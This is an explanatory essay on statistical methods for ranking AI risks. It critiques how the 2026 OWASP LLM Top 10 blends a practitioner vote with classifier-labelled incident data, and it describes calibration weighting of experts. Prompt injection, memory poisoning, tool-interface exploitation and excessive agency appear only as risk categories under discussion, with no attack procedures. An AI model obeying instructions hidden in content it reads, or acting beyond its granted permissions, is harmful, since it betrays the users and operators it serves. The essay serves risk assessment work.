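# How to combine expert judgment with sparse incident data when ranking AI risks

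## Two sources of evidence and three ways to combine them

Risk ranking means putting the ways a system can go wrong in order, so that the people responsible for it know what to work on first. For AI, these are failure modes, which are defined ways in which an AI system or its use goes wrong, such as leaking confidential data or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A security team with twenty failure modes and money for four new controls needs a ranking to decide which failure modes to address now and which to leave until the next budget.

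Two kinds of evidence bear on the ranking, expert judgment and the incident record. Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting experts' probabilities or ranges for an uncertain quantity, though much of the expert input on AI risk is looser and amounts to a survey or a vote. The incident record is the counted events of a given kind, together with how they came to be counted.

Expert judgment and incident data are both weak sources of evidence about AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the experts' lists. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that 22 specialists at a workshop had several complaints about incident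 data. Developers publicize successes more readily than failures, the specialists said, many entries show that something happened without showing what the AI system did, and it is often hard to tell how much of an incident to attribute to the AI and how much to the people using it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues would like to see expert judgment, incident data and test results combined, but they say that how to do this in a principled way is an open problem.

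At least three methods could combine expert judgment with the incident record: blending the two at fixed weights, weighting experts by how well they do on test questions, and using Bayes' rule to update an expert estimate with the record. In practice, choosing among them means deciding when the record should outweigh expert judgment.

### Pooling the experts and bringing in the record

If six experts give different estimates of how often a failure mode occurs, and a database holds two confirmed cases, the analyst has to combine evidence in two steps. The first is to turn the six estimates into a single expert view, which statisticians call pooling. The second is to combine that view with the two cases. These steps are easy to confuse because both involve "weights". A complaint that the experts have too much weight could mean that their opinion counts for too much relative to the data, or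 that the wrong experts dominate the panel, and these problems have different remedies.

Calibration weighting is a way to pool expert judgments. The analyst asks each expert calibration questions from the expert's own field, with answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight in the average to experts who score better. The resulting calibration-weighted pool may summarize the panel much better than a plain average, but it does not yet take into account the two cases in the database.

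Bayesian updating starts from one probability distribution and revises it using the number of recorded incidents. The starting distribution can come from one expert, a panel or an older study, and the method doesn't specify which.

Fixed weights can combine the experts' judgments with one another or combine their joint view with incident data. Giving each of the six experts a weight of one sixth produces an equal-weight pool, the plain average of their probability distributions. The 2026 list of security risks for large language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) uses a fixed-weight blend, with three quarters of the weight on the experts' joint view and one quarter on the incident data.

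| Method | Pools the experts? | Brings in the record? | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Yes, as an equal-weight pool | Yes, as a fixed-weight blend | A choice made in advance |
| Calibration weighting | Yes | No | Scores on calibration questions |
| Bayesian updating | No | Yes | How firm the expert view is, and how much data there is |

So a team can use calibration weighting first and Bayesian updating second. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, which traces the path of steel through the United States economy in 2012. They interviewed eight experts from steel companies, universities, a consultancy and the United States Geological Survey, weighted them by their answers to test questions, and pooled the answers into one distribution per quantity. Then they updated those distributions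 with published production statistics, which narrowed the uncertainty. A team therefore has two separate choices to make, whether to pool the experts with equal or calibration-based weights, and whether to combine the result with data through a fixed-weight blend or a Bayesian update.

### Event rates, priors and posteriors

An incident count means little until an analyst divides it by exposure, the amount of operation during which incidents could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in deployment-years, where one deployment-year is one installation running for one year. Three data leaks in 300 deployment-years give a rate of 0.01 per deployment-year, while three in six deployment-years give 0.5. A public database would show the same three entries in both cases, so the analyst has to find the exposure elsewhere.

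Short records can also mislead by chance. If a failure mode occurs once in ten deployment-years on average, and the events are independent, there is a 37% probability of seeing none in ten deployment-years. An empty record of that length is therefore compatible with a rate of zero and with a rate high enough to worry about. Counts also depend on the reporting probability, the chance that an event appears in the record. If one event in five is reported, ten entries represent about fifty events, and a ranking by raw counts will favor the kinds of failure people are most willing to report.

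Bayesian updating accounts for chance explicitly. Before looking at the record, the analyst sets a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates. It might put most of its weight between one event in ten years and one in a hundred. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each rate by the probability that this rate would have produced the observed count over the observed exposure, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The resulting distribution, the posterior, shifts weight toward the rates under which the observed count was more likely.

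A training example from the NRC, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a feel for the size of the effect. The event is a loss of offsite power, in which a nuclear plant loses its supply from the grid. The prior, which here comes from an earlier study of blackout risk and not from a panel, has a mean of 0.036 events per year, or one in 28 years. The record is one event in 9.2 operating years, which on its own suggests 0.109 per year, three times as much. The posterior mean works out at 0.049, or about one in 21 years. It stays near the prior because this particular prior is as firm as a record of 44 reactor-years would be, and nine more years cannot shift it far. (The formula comes with the pipe-break case, which works it through.)

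A fixed-weight blend of the same two numbers, with three quarters of the weight on the prior, gives 0.054, almost the same as the Bayesian estimate. If the record grew to ten events in 92 years, the observed rate would not change, so the blend would still give 0.054, but the Bayesian estimate would rise to 0.085. A weight that was about right for nine years of data would then put far too much on the prior. This arithmetic is the core of the case against fixed weights, though I don't think the example should settle the argument, because real AI records have reporting problems that it lacks.

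For the update to be valid, the experts' prior must not already reflect the incident record. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgments without some data to calibrate on, so an AI panel has probably read about the same incidents that the analyst is about to count. Updating the panel's estimate with those incidents counts them twice and makes the posterior too confident. The analyst can avoid this by eliciting the estimate first and updating only on later incidents. If that isn't possible, the analyst can ask the experts which incidents they already knew about and treat their estimate as less certain.

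### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Even an equally weighted average of two experts' estimates can be arithmetic or geometric. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of a failure at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean, which is half the sum, is about 5 in 10,000. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is about 3 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is about 16 times larger.

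The arithmetic mean is close to half the higher figure, however low the other one is. If the calmer expert had said 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely change, while the geometric mean would drop to 1 in a million. One alarmed expert can therefore keep the arithmetic mean high, while one dismissive expert can make the geometric mean very low, or zero if their estimate is zero.

The choice of mean can reverse a ranking even when the experts' estimates stay the same. If both experts put the probability of a second failure mode at 1 in 10,000, the disputed failure mode ranks above it by the arithmetic mean (5 in 10,000) but below it by the geometric mean (3 in 100,000).

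When applied to whole distributions, the two versions are called linear and logarithmic pooling, and there are decent arguments for each. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for logarithmic pooling with an example in which a monster is under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed, another checks the second, and neither finds it. A linear pool gives the third bed a probability of just under 50%. A logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is far more sensible because it gives proper weight to the near-zero probability each expert assigns to the bed they checked. The same work notes that logarithmic pooling has typically done better on real data. However, such comparisons require questions whose answers become known, so they are weak evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

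*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), however, points out that when experts' distributions barely overlap, a logarithmic pool can put most of its weight in the gap between them, on values that no expert thought likely. The 3 in 100,000 above is one such value. If one expert is right and the other is wrong, and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability to act on. In the monster story, by contrast, each expert knows something that the other does not.

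For the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), a panel estimated how often pipes in nuclear plants would break. The group estimates were more sensitive to the averaging method than to the other assumptions the analysts varied, which included the shape of the distributions and a correction for overconfidence. Geometric means were close to the panel's medians and generally consistent with operating experience, while arithmetic means were significantly higher. The NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every use.

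When experts' probabilities are averaged in a linear pool, Dong and colleagues note, pooling first and then updating gives a different answer from letting each expert update separately and pooling the results. Applying Bayes' rule to the pool shifts weight toward the experts whose priors made the record more probable, whereas separate updates leave the weights unchanged. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer in either order, but the pooled probability of "A or B" may not equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B, even when the two exclude each other. No pooling formula avoids both problems. An analyst who uses a linear pool should fix the order in advance, and pooling first has the advantage of using the record to adjust how much weight each expert gets.

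### What the ranking ranks

A ranking can order failure modes by frequency, severity, expected harm (frequency multiplied by average severity), or something vaguer that respondents call importance or concern. Standard definitions of risk combine the probability of harm with its severity, including the international standard cited in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an engineering method that ranks failure modes by a score based on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

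Ranking risks by frequency can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected harm. Consider a chatbot error that happens 100 times a year and costs $10,000 each time, and a breach that happens once in ten years and costs $50 million. The error is a thousand times more frequent, but the breach has the higher expected harm, at $5 million a year against $1 million. If experts rank by expected harm and the database ranks by frequency, averaging the two ranks with equal weights produces a tie that doesn't estimate frequency, expected harm or any other quantity.

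Averaging two signals is meaningful only if they estimate the same quantity. Averaging works by letting errors cancel, but a frequency and an expected harm are different quantities, so more data will not close the gap between them. The analyst first has to put both signals in the same terms, for instance by multiplying each recorded rate by an estimate of severity or by asking the experts for event rates.

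Expert judgment and incident data already disagree in AI risk rankings. For the OWASP list, surveyed practitioners scored each risk's importance, while the incident data were used to estimate how often each risk led to an incident. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) found that prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack, ranked first among the experts and twelfth in the incident data. They think this is because companies defend heavily against it, so the record includes only the attacks that got through, while the experts consider the whole attack surface. If so, both rankings could be accurate. Expert answers can also change with the question. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts picked their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.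 Part of that gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but picked concerns from the whole list.

### Why look at reactors, volcanoes and earthquakes

Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and seismologists have long used expert panels to assess rare but serious events. Some of their records later grew, so the experts' estimates can be checked against them. In one case, NRC analysts updated the 1970 to 2004 frequencies of pipe-failure precursors (lesser events that can lead to the serious one and are common enough to count) with American operating experience from after 2004. AI has few expert estimates old enough for such a check. Jackson and colleagues also stress that nuclear engineers can usually specify and bound their failure modes in advance, while developers of general-purpose AI cannot. The methods therefore transfer best to failure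 modes defined tightly enough that two people reading the same incident report would count it the same way.

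## A fixed-weight blend: the 2026 OWASP list of LLM security risks

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Since 2023 it has published a ranked list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs). Companies use the list to decide which risks to control, test for or audit. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone. The 2026 edition, published in August, is the first to blend that judgment with incident data.

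Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the list, give the fullest account of how the blend works. They call their paper an exploratory analysis by two working-group members and say that it does not speak for OWASP, so it can't by itself establish how OWASP produced the official list. But accounts of the official document agree with the paper on the main points. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders say in the document that the vote got three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter, and that this balance determined every final position. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document repeatedly, gives the same weights and the same total of 7,714 incidents. The published order also fits the tiers that Lambros and Wilson derive. It is less certain that OWASP used every statistical step described below.

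### How 29 survey answers and 7,714 incidents became one ranking

The working group began with 20 candidate risks, ten of them from the 2025 list. Six were new, including persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the memory an AI system keeps between sessions. The other four were narrower risks that the group merged into entries already on the list. About 29 practitioners scored each candidate for importance, and their scores gave each one a median rank.

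The incident data came from four public databases. Three (CVE, GHSA and OSV) catalog software vulnerabilities, while the fourth, AIAAIC, collects harms and controversies involving AI, mostly as summaries of news stories. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each report and either assigned it to one of the 20 candidates or marked it out of scope. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had a usable label, and all but 342 of these came from the vulnerability catalogs.

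Because the models made classification mistakes, Lambros and Wilson estimated each risk's true rate instead of ranking the risks by raw counts. They used a negative-binomial measurement-error model, which treats the counts as imperfect readings and corrects them for known classifier errors. The negative binomial distribution allows more scatter in the counts than the Poisson distribution does, so it suits incidents that arrive in bursts. The model's output is 16,000 random draws from the posterior, each a plausible set of rates for all the risks.

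The blending happens separately in each draw. The program pairs the drawn rates with a similar draw of the expert ranking, which is uncertain too, and converts both to z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the average. Each risk then gets a combined score:

score = 0.75 × (vote z-score) + 0.25 × (incident z-score)

Suppose one risk is 1.5 standard deviations above average in the vote and 0.5 below average in the incident data. Its score is 1.125 − 0.125 = 1.0. A second risk is 0.5 above average in the vote and 2 above in the data, so it scores 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875 and ranks lower. With these weights, a risk that trails by one standard deviation in the vote must lead by more than three in the data to rank higher. Ranking the risks in each of the 16,000 draws gives each risk a range of positions, which shows how certain its rank is.

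A blend with these weights will nearly always resemble the vote, because the incident data gets a quarter of the weight but less than a quarter of the influence. Each signal's share of the variation in final scores depends on the square of its weight, and 0.75 squared is nine times 0.25 squared. If the vote and the data are unrelated, the vote accounts for 90% of the variation and the data for 10%.

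When the group merged a narrow risk into a broader one, it added the narrow one's incident rate to the broader one's and kept the better of the two vote ranks. The group used only the vote to rank three risks: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search systems that supply an LLM with documents), and unbounded consumption (requests that run up huge computing bills or overload a service). Nearly all the incidents for these three came from one kind of database, so Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many the classifier had missed.

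### Correcting the counts for classifier errors

Two error rates matter for the correction. Precision is the share of the incidents labeled as a given risk that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the incidents that really belong to it that the classifier found. Together they turn a count of labels into an estimate of true cases:

true cases = labeled cases × precision / recall

If the classifier labels 100 incidents as vector and embedding weaknesses, about 13 of those labels are correct, because Lambros and Wilson estimate its precision for this risk at 13%. If the classifier found 65% of all the real cases (a made-up figure), the corrected count is 13 / 0.65 = 20.

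Correcting for low precision therefore lowers a count, and correcting for low recall raises it, so the net correction is upward only when recall is lower than precision. Lambros and Wilson get this backwards in one passage, where they write that risks with low precision "get large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. Elsewhere they describe a downward correction for misclassified incidents, so the slip is probably in the wording and not in the model.

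Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply chain risks down to the 13% above. Some of the estimates rest on very little data. For one of the merged risks, using fine-tuning to undo a model's safety training, only one label was checked, and the estimate of 33% has a 90% interval from 3% to 78%. The statistical model started from a prior that treats every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and that one label, which was wrong, moved the mean from 50% to 33%.

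The correction is weakest for the AIAAIC reports. All 323 hand checks of precision used incidents from the vulnerability catalogs, so the model uses the same flat prior for AIAAIC. Lambros and Wilson also had no direct measurement of AIAAIC recall for 16 of the 20 risks, so they assumed about 1%. They call this assumption conservative, but it strongly affects the estimated number of cases. Ten AIAAIC reports with 50% precision and 1% recall imply 500 true cases, more than the 465 implied by 400 vulnerability reports with 93% precision and 80% recall. With 2% recall, the 500 would drop to 250. The model gives such estimates wide uncertainty and does not simply add them up, so it is hard to tell how much it changes the final ranking. The assumption matters most for risks whose incidents come largely from AIAAIC, mainly misinformation.

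Lambros and Wilson also leave unclear which classifier produced the counts. They report that the three models marked 2,394 incidents, more than a third of the labeled total, as out of scope. Later they say that the 2026 classifier never uses that label and assigns every incident to a risk, including the roughly 38% of their hand-labeled sample that belongs under none. These descriptions can't both apply to the same classifier. If the second applies to the counts behind the ranking, the categories with the most incidents contain many irrelevant reports, which the precision correction has to remove.

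That correction depends heavily on one person, the project's author, who labeled the 1,200 incidents in the "gold set" used to measure recall and as part of the evidence on precision. The reviewer first labeled each incident blind, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The blind labels disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels did so in only 553 cases, or 46%. If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer about 350 times after seeing it. Some of those switches were surely right, but they make the gold set less independent of the classifiers it is used to evaluate. Without a second reviewer, nobody can say how often two careful people would agree. In a small outside check on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had curated, the classification reproduced only 26% of the labels.

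### Where the vote and the incident data disagree

Lambros and Wilson compare the expert and incident rankings using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It penalizes small differences in rank less than large ones. They get a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes both chance-level and moderate agreement, so the result is weak evidence either way. This is partly because only 17 risks had usable incident ranks, and most of those ranks are uncertain by ten places or more.

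The two rankings agree on some risks, such as sensitive information disclosure, in which an application leaks private or confidential data. It is near the top of both. The table shows the five largest disagreements. Its last two columns are simple weighted averages of the two median ranks. They leave out the z-scores and the merging of risks, so they show only roughly how much the results depend on the weights.

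| Candidate risk | Expert rank (interval) | Incident rank (interval) | Average at 75/25 | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | 7 | 10 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | 9.25 | 11.5 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 10.25 | 7.5 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | 14.75 | 12.5 |

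(MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.)

At 75/25, prompt injection is far ahead of misinformation. At 50/50 they are only one place apart, and misinformation moves ahead once the vote's weight drops below about 45%. Misinformation overtakes persistent memory poisoning once the vote's weight drops below 61%. Lambros and Wilson report no results for other weights, although the choice of weights is the part of their method with the least evidence.

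### Do the explanations for the gaps hold up?

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten by raw incident count, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The official document gives the same explanation for the low count as Lambros and Wilson, that strong defenses keep most attacks out of the record. Invicti says the document calls this a "defense effect".

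The defense effect is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The count would also be low if victims seldom reported attacks or if the databases were a poor place to look for them. There is good reason to suspect the databases, because about 95% of the labeled incidents come from vulnerability catalogs, which mostly list flaws in particular products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Prompt injection is a weakness of LLMs in general. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so defenses can make an attack less likely but can't rule it out. A catalog of product flaws may therefore contain few entries for prompt injection, however well or badly companies defend against it.

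If strong defenses keep the count low, the count suggests that the defenses work and that dropping them would be a mistake. If the catalogs mostly miss prompt injection, its incident rank means very little and should get close to zero weight. Data on blocked attempts, or on success rates at companies with weak defenses, could help distinguish between these two explanations.

The sources give conflicting explanations of why the vote and the data disagree about misinformation. Lambros and Wilson point to the many deepfakes and pieces of AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC, and note that a political deepfake fits three of the categories at once because it is misleading, serves as a weapon and uses video. They put the probability that the vote and the data disagree at 99%, but warn that this doesn't measure how underrated the risk is. The official document, in a passage quoted by Invicti, goes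 further by concluding that when a model's confident wrong answer turns into a wrong action, the failure "lands more often than the vote assumes."

That conclusion doesn't follow if deepfakes make up much of the count. People who make deepfakes use AI to deceive on purpose, whereas an AI agent that files a false bug report because the model invented a flaw has made a mistake. The two problems have different remedies, and counting deepfakes reveals little about how often such mistakes happen. To find out whether practitioners underrate them, OWASP would need to split the category and count again.

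Lambros and Wilson also cite deepfakes and disinformation to explain the 863 incidents under weaponized LLM abuse, a category they say is defined very broadly. But there are only 342 labeled AIAAIC incidents. If the 863 are labeled incidents, at least 521 of them came from the vulnerability catalogs, which probably contain few deepfakes. Some may be advisories that the classifier assigned to this category because no other fit better.

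For persistent memory poisoning and MCP tool exploitation, the explanation is that the threats are too new to have left a public record. This is probably the most convincing of the five explanations, and it is stronger when exposure is considered. The model as Lambros and Wilson describe it has no term for the number of systems in which each failure could occur. If only one application in fifty kept a persistent memory, ten poisoning incidents would mean a far higher rate per exposed system than ten incidents of a kind that can affect every application. The risk could then be serious for companies that use memory, even if the count is low.

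All five explanations support the vote or at least excuse it. Each may be right, but Lambros and Wilson test none of them. Their preregistered plan fixed the model and the data but did not specify what would count as evidence against the experts. If every gap is explained in a way that favors the expert ranking, the incident data can't do much to correct it.

### The final list

Lambros and Wilson sort the ten final entries into three tiers. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure form the top tier, reaching the top three in 99% and 95% of the draws. A simpler blend that uses only ranks reverses their order. The middle tier contains excessive agency (giving an AI system more permissions or autonomy than it needs), supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Unbounded consumption ranks first in the bottom tier, followed by misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks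 of the instructions and other background that an application gives its model), vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Each of the last four reaches the top five in fewer than one draw in 20, and Lambros and Wilson decline to rank them against each other.

The official list still ranks them, with misinformation seventh and improper output handling tenth. Invicti treats misinformation's rise from ninth place in 2025 to seventh as a sign that data with even a quarter of the weight can move an entry. But the draws don't separate seventh place from tenth, and the rise could also come from the practitioners' new vote in 2026. Comparing the 2026 blend with the 2026 vote alone would isolate the effect of the data.

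The 2026 list contains no example of incident data moving a risk to another tier against the experts' judgment. Lambros and Wilson say that the data's quarter of the weight is enough to move a risk by a full tier when the vote and the data are far apart, and ReversingLabs reports the same claim from the official document. But misinformation, which has the widest gap between the vote and the data, is still in the bottom tier. The only risk that Lambros and Wilson describe as clearly changing tier is excessive agency, where the vote and the data agreed, according to Invicti.

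Merging categories may have raised prompt injection's rank in the incident data, which was twelfth before the merger. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, reports that the 2026 edition put cross-modal attacks (those that use images, video or audio) under prompt injection. If these are the incidents that Lambros and Wilson label "cross-modal safety bypass", the final blend adds them to prompt injection's rate. The classifier assigns too many incidents to that label, which has an estimated precision of 44%, and even a political deepfake could fit it. Some of the incident evidence for prompt injection, the top risk on the list, may therefore have nothing to do with hidden instructions.

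### Is three quarters the right weight for the vote?

One argument for the weights is that the list is a consensus product, so the consensus should count most. This is reasonable if the aim is to report what practitioners think, but then it's unclear why the data should get any weight. If the aim is to rank the risks themselves, the experts' weight should depend on how good their judgment is, which the method doesn't measure.

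Three quarters of the weight rests on the survey that Lambros and Wilson describe, which had about 29 respondents, but Invicti defends the weights as respect for the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing the guide, and that many people may well have drafted and reviewed the text.

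Another argument is that the incident data are noisy and come from a single corpus, so they should not be able to overturn the vote. The classifier's problems make that a fair reason for caution. But the quarter-weight is the same for nearly all risks, even though some have much better data than others. The classifier's precision is 93% for supply chain risks and 31% for hidden context exposure. The 16,000 draws give a badly measured risk a wider range of positions, but they don't reduce the weight on its data.

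The fixed weight pulls a risk toward the middle of the ranking when its incident data are almost uninformative. For example, two risks might both be 0.8 standard deviations above average in the vote. One has no usable data, so it is scored on the vote alone and gets 0.8. The other has data so poor that its incident z-score varies widely from draw to draw and averages zero, so its average score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Neither risk has useful incident evidence, yet the second ranks lower. A method that adjusted the weight to the quality of the data would give the two nearly the same score.

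The third argument is about new threats. Lambros and Wilson say that because the list is supposed to warn people, expert judgment should count for more than incident counts when a threat is too recent to have a record. That is a good reason to trust the experts about persistent memory poisoning, but a poor one to give them the same weight on prompt injection, which Invicti calls the oldest and best-known class of LLM vulnerability. For new threats, the weights mattered less than the decision about which risks were eligible, because the working group had decided to keep all six new candidates out of the published ten. Persistent memory poisoning, which the experts ranked fourth out of 20, has no entry of its own, although prompt injection covers some of it and OWASP has a separate list for AI agents.

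The vote measures importance and the incident data measure frequency, a mismatch that even perfect data would not fix. Advait Patel, a security engineer, similarly told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the data show what has caused harm. Converting both to z-scores removes their units and makes them easy to add, but the sum still mixes importance and frequency. Asking the 29 practitioners about frequency and severity separately would have allowed a like-for-like comparison with the data.

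### What the robustness test covers

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is robust, because better classifiers do not change it. They fixed the rule for declaring a winner in advance, then had four models relabel the evaluation set. None beat the existing classifier, which scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy, compared with 0.744 for the best of the four. Balanced accuracy averages the results over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The incident ranking from the existing classifier also correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from the reviewer's labels.

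These results give some reassurance about the incident ranking. They don't test whether the expert ranking is robust, because relabeling incidents doesn't change anyone's vote. The reviewer's labels also calibrated the classifier, so the results would not reveal a mistake the reviewer made consistently.

Lambros and Wilson call the four models "frontier" classifiers, but Llama 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large date from 2024 and Qwen3-235B from 2025. All four were well behind the best models by the time the list came out. Three of them also appear to be the same models that voted on the incident labels. A new test with current models would take fairly little work, since Lambros and Wilson have published their code, their labels and most of the incident texts. It would be especially useful for out-of-scope reports, because the existing classifier catches none of them, while one of the four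 older models caught 49%.

### No rule for changing the weight

Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data "to really weigh into the decision making." In effect, the weight on incident data went from zero to a quarter because the project leaders judged that the data had become good enough. That may have been sensible, but the method has no rule for how good the data must be or when the weight should rise again. If the next edition had ten times as many incidents, two independent reviewers and a measured recall for every risk, the data would still get a quarter of the weight, as it would if the databases got worse. Lambros and Wilson say that full publication of their analysis would need an independently labeled gold set, outside statistical review and a broader corpus, but they don't say how much weight the incident data would then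 deserve.

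## Weighting experts by their calibration: the Classical Model studies

The Classical Model tests how good each expert is at judging risk, whereas OWASP's method counts every practitioner's vote equally without any such test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the model in the late 1980s. He named it by analogy with classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how strongly known facts support it. Analysts have since used it in more than 90 commissioned studies, on subjects from nuclear safety to invasive carp.

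Like any calibration weighting, it leaves the incident record out, except that past events can supply the answers to calibration questions.

### What the experts are asked

For each uncertain quantity, an expert gives three estimates, which the true value should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. The middle estimate is the expert's median, and the other two bound the expert's 90% range.

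Some of the questions are those the study is meant to answer. The others are calibration questions. There are usually 10 to 15 of these, according to *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues. In a study of foodborne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

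Good calibration questions are hard to write. Hemming and colleagues say they should draw on the same knowledge as the main questions, use the same format, and be neither easy to guess nor so obscure that an expert could not form a judgment. They prefer questions about future events. General-knowledge questions are not suitable. Dong and colleagues describe an early experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, but about the same on questions outside their field.

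In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) advise against mailing a questionnaire to a large group and hoping for enough replies. They distinguish sharply between surveys and structured elicitation, and the OWASP vote was a survey by that standard.

### From ten answers to a score

An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts where the answers actually fell and computes the relative information, which measures how far the observed shares (s) depart from the stated ones (p):

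I(s, p) = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

An empty interval adds zero. The analyst then multiplies the result by 2N, where N is the number of questions. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this figure roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable of this kind would be at least as large as the figure observed. (Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the formulas in full.)

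Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

| | Expected if the ranges are right | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Relative information | 0 | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2N × relative information | 0 | 0.89 | 15.0 |
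| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

For expert A, the two outer intervals contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139 and the two middle ones contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. The unrounded terms sum to 0.044. Six out of ten answers fell outside expert B's 90% ranges, when about one should have.

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five above the expert's medians and five below, scores 0.55 no matter how wide the ranges are. The score therefore penalizes narrow ranges much more than wide ones, at least on short tests.

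The score also depends on the number of questions. If expert B did as badly on 20 questions, with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, the score would fall from 0.002 to about one in a million. Before comparing studies with different numbers of questions, Cooke recalculates the scores using the smaller number.

### The information score, the weights and the cutoff

Experts can easily give wide ranges, so the model has a second score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than a flat one over that interval, averaged over the questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale.

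Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. If expert A gives the values 30, 50 and 70, the information score is 0.55. If expert B gives 40, 50 and 60, it is 1.15. Expert B's range is half as wide and the score is roughly double, which matches a rule of thumb in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If these ranges are typical of the two experts, A gets 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and B gets 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002, so A has 99.5% of the total weight. Statistical accuracy scores often vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores vary much less, so statistical accuracy largely determines the weights. Information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts with similar statistical accuracy.

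Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. The theory requires a cutoff because honest answers wouldn't otherwise maximize an expert's expected score in the long run, but it doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits the statistician Simon French with the usual way of choosing it. The software tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the pool the highest product of accuracy and information. This often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight. Some practitioners, notably Willy Aspinall, who has run several of the volcano studies, prefer a cutoff low enough to give every expert some weight.

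### How well calibrated are experts?

Most experts score badly on statistical accuracy, even when answering questions from their own fields. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, 227 of 320 experts scored below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, conclude that fewer than a third were statistically accurate. The set later grew to 49 studies, in which only 140 of 530 experts reached 0.05.

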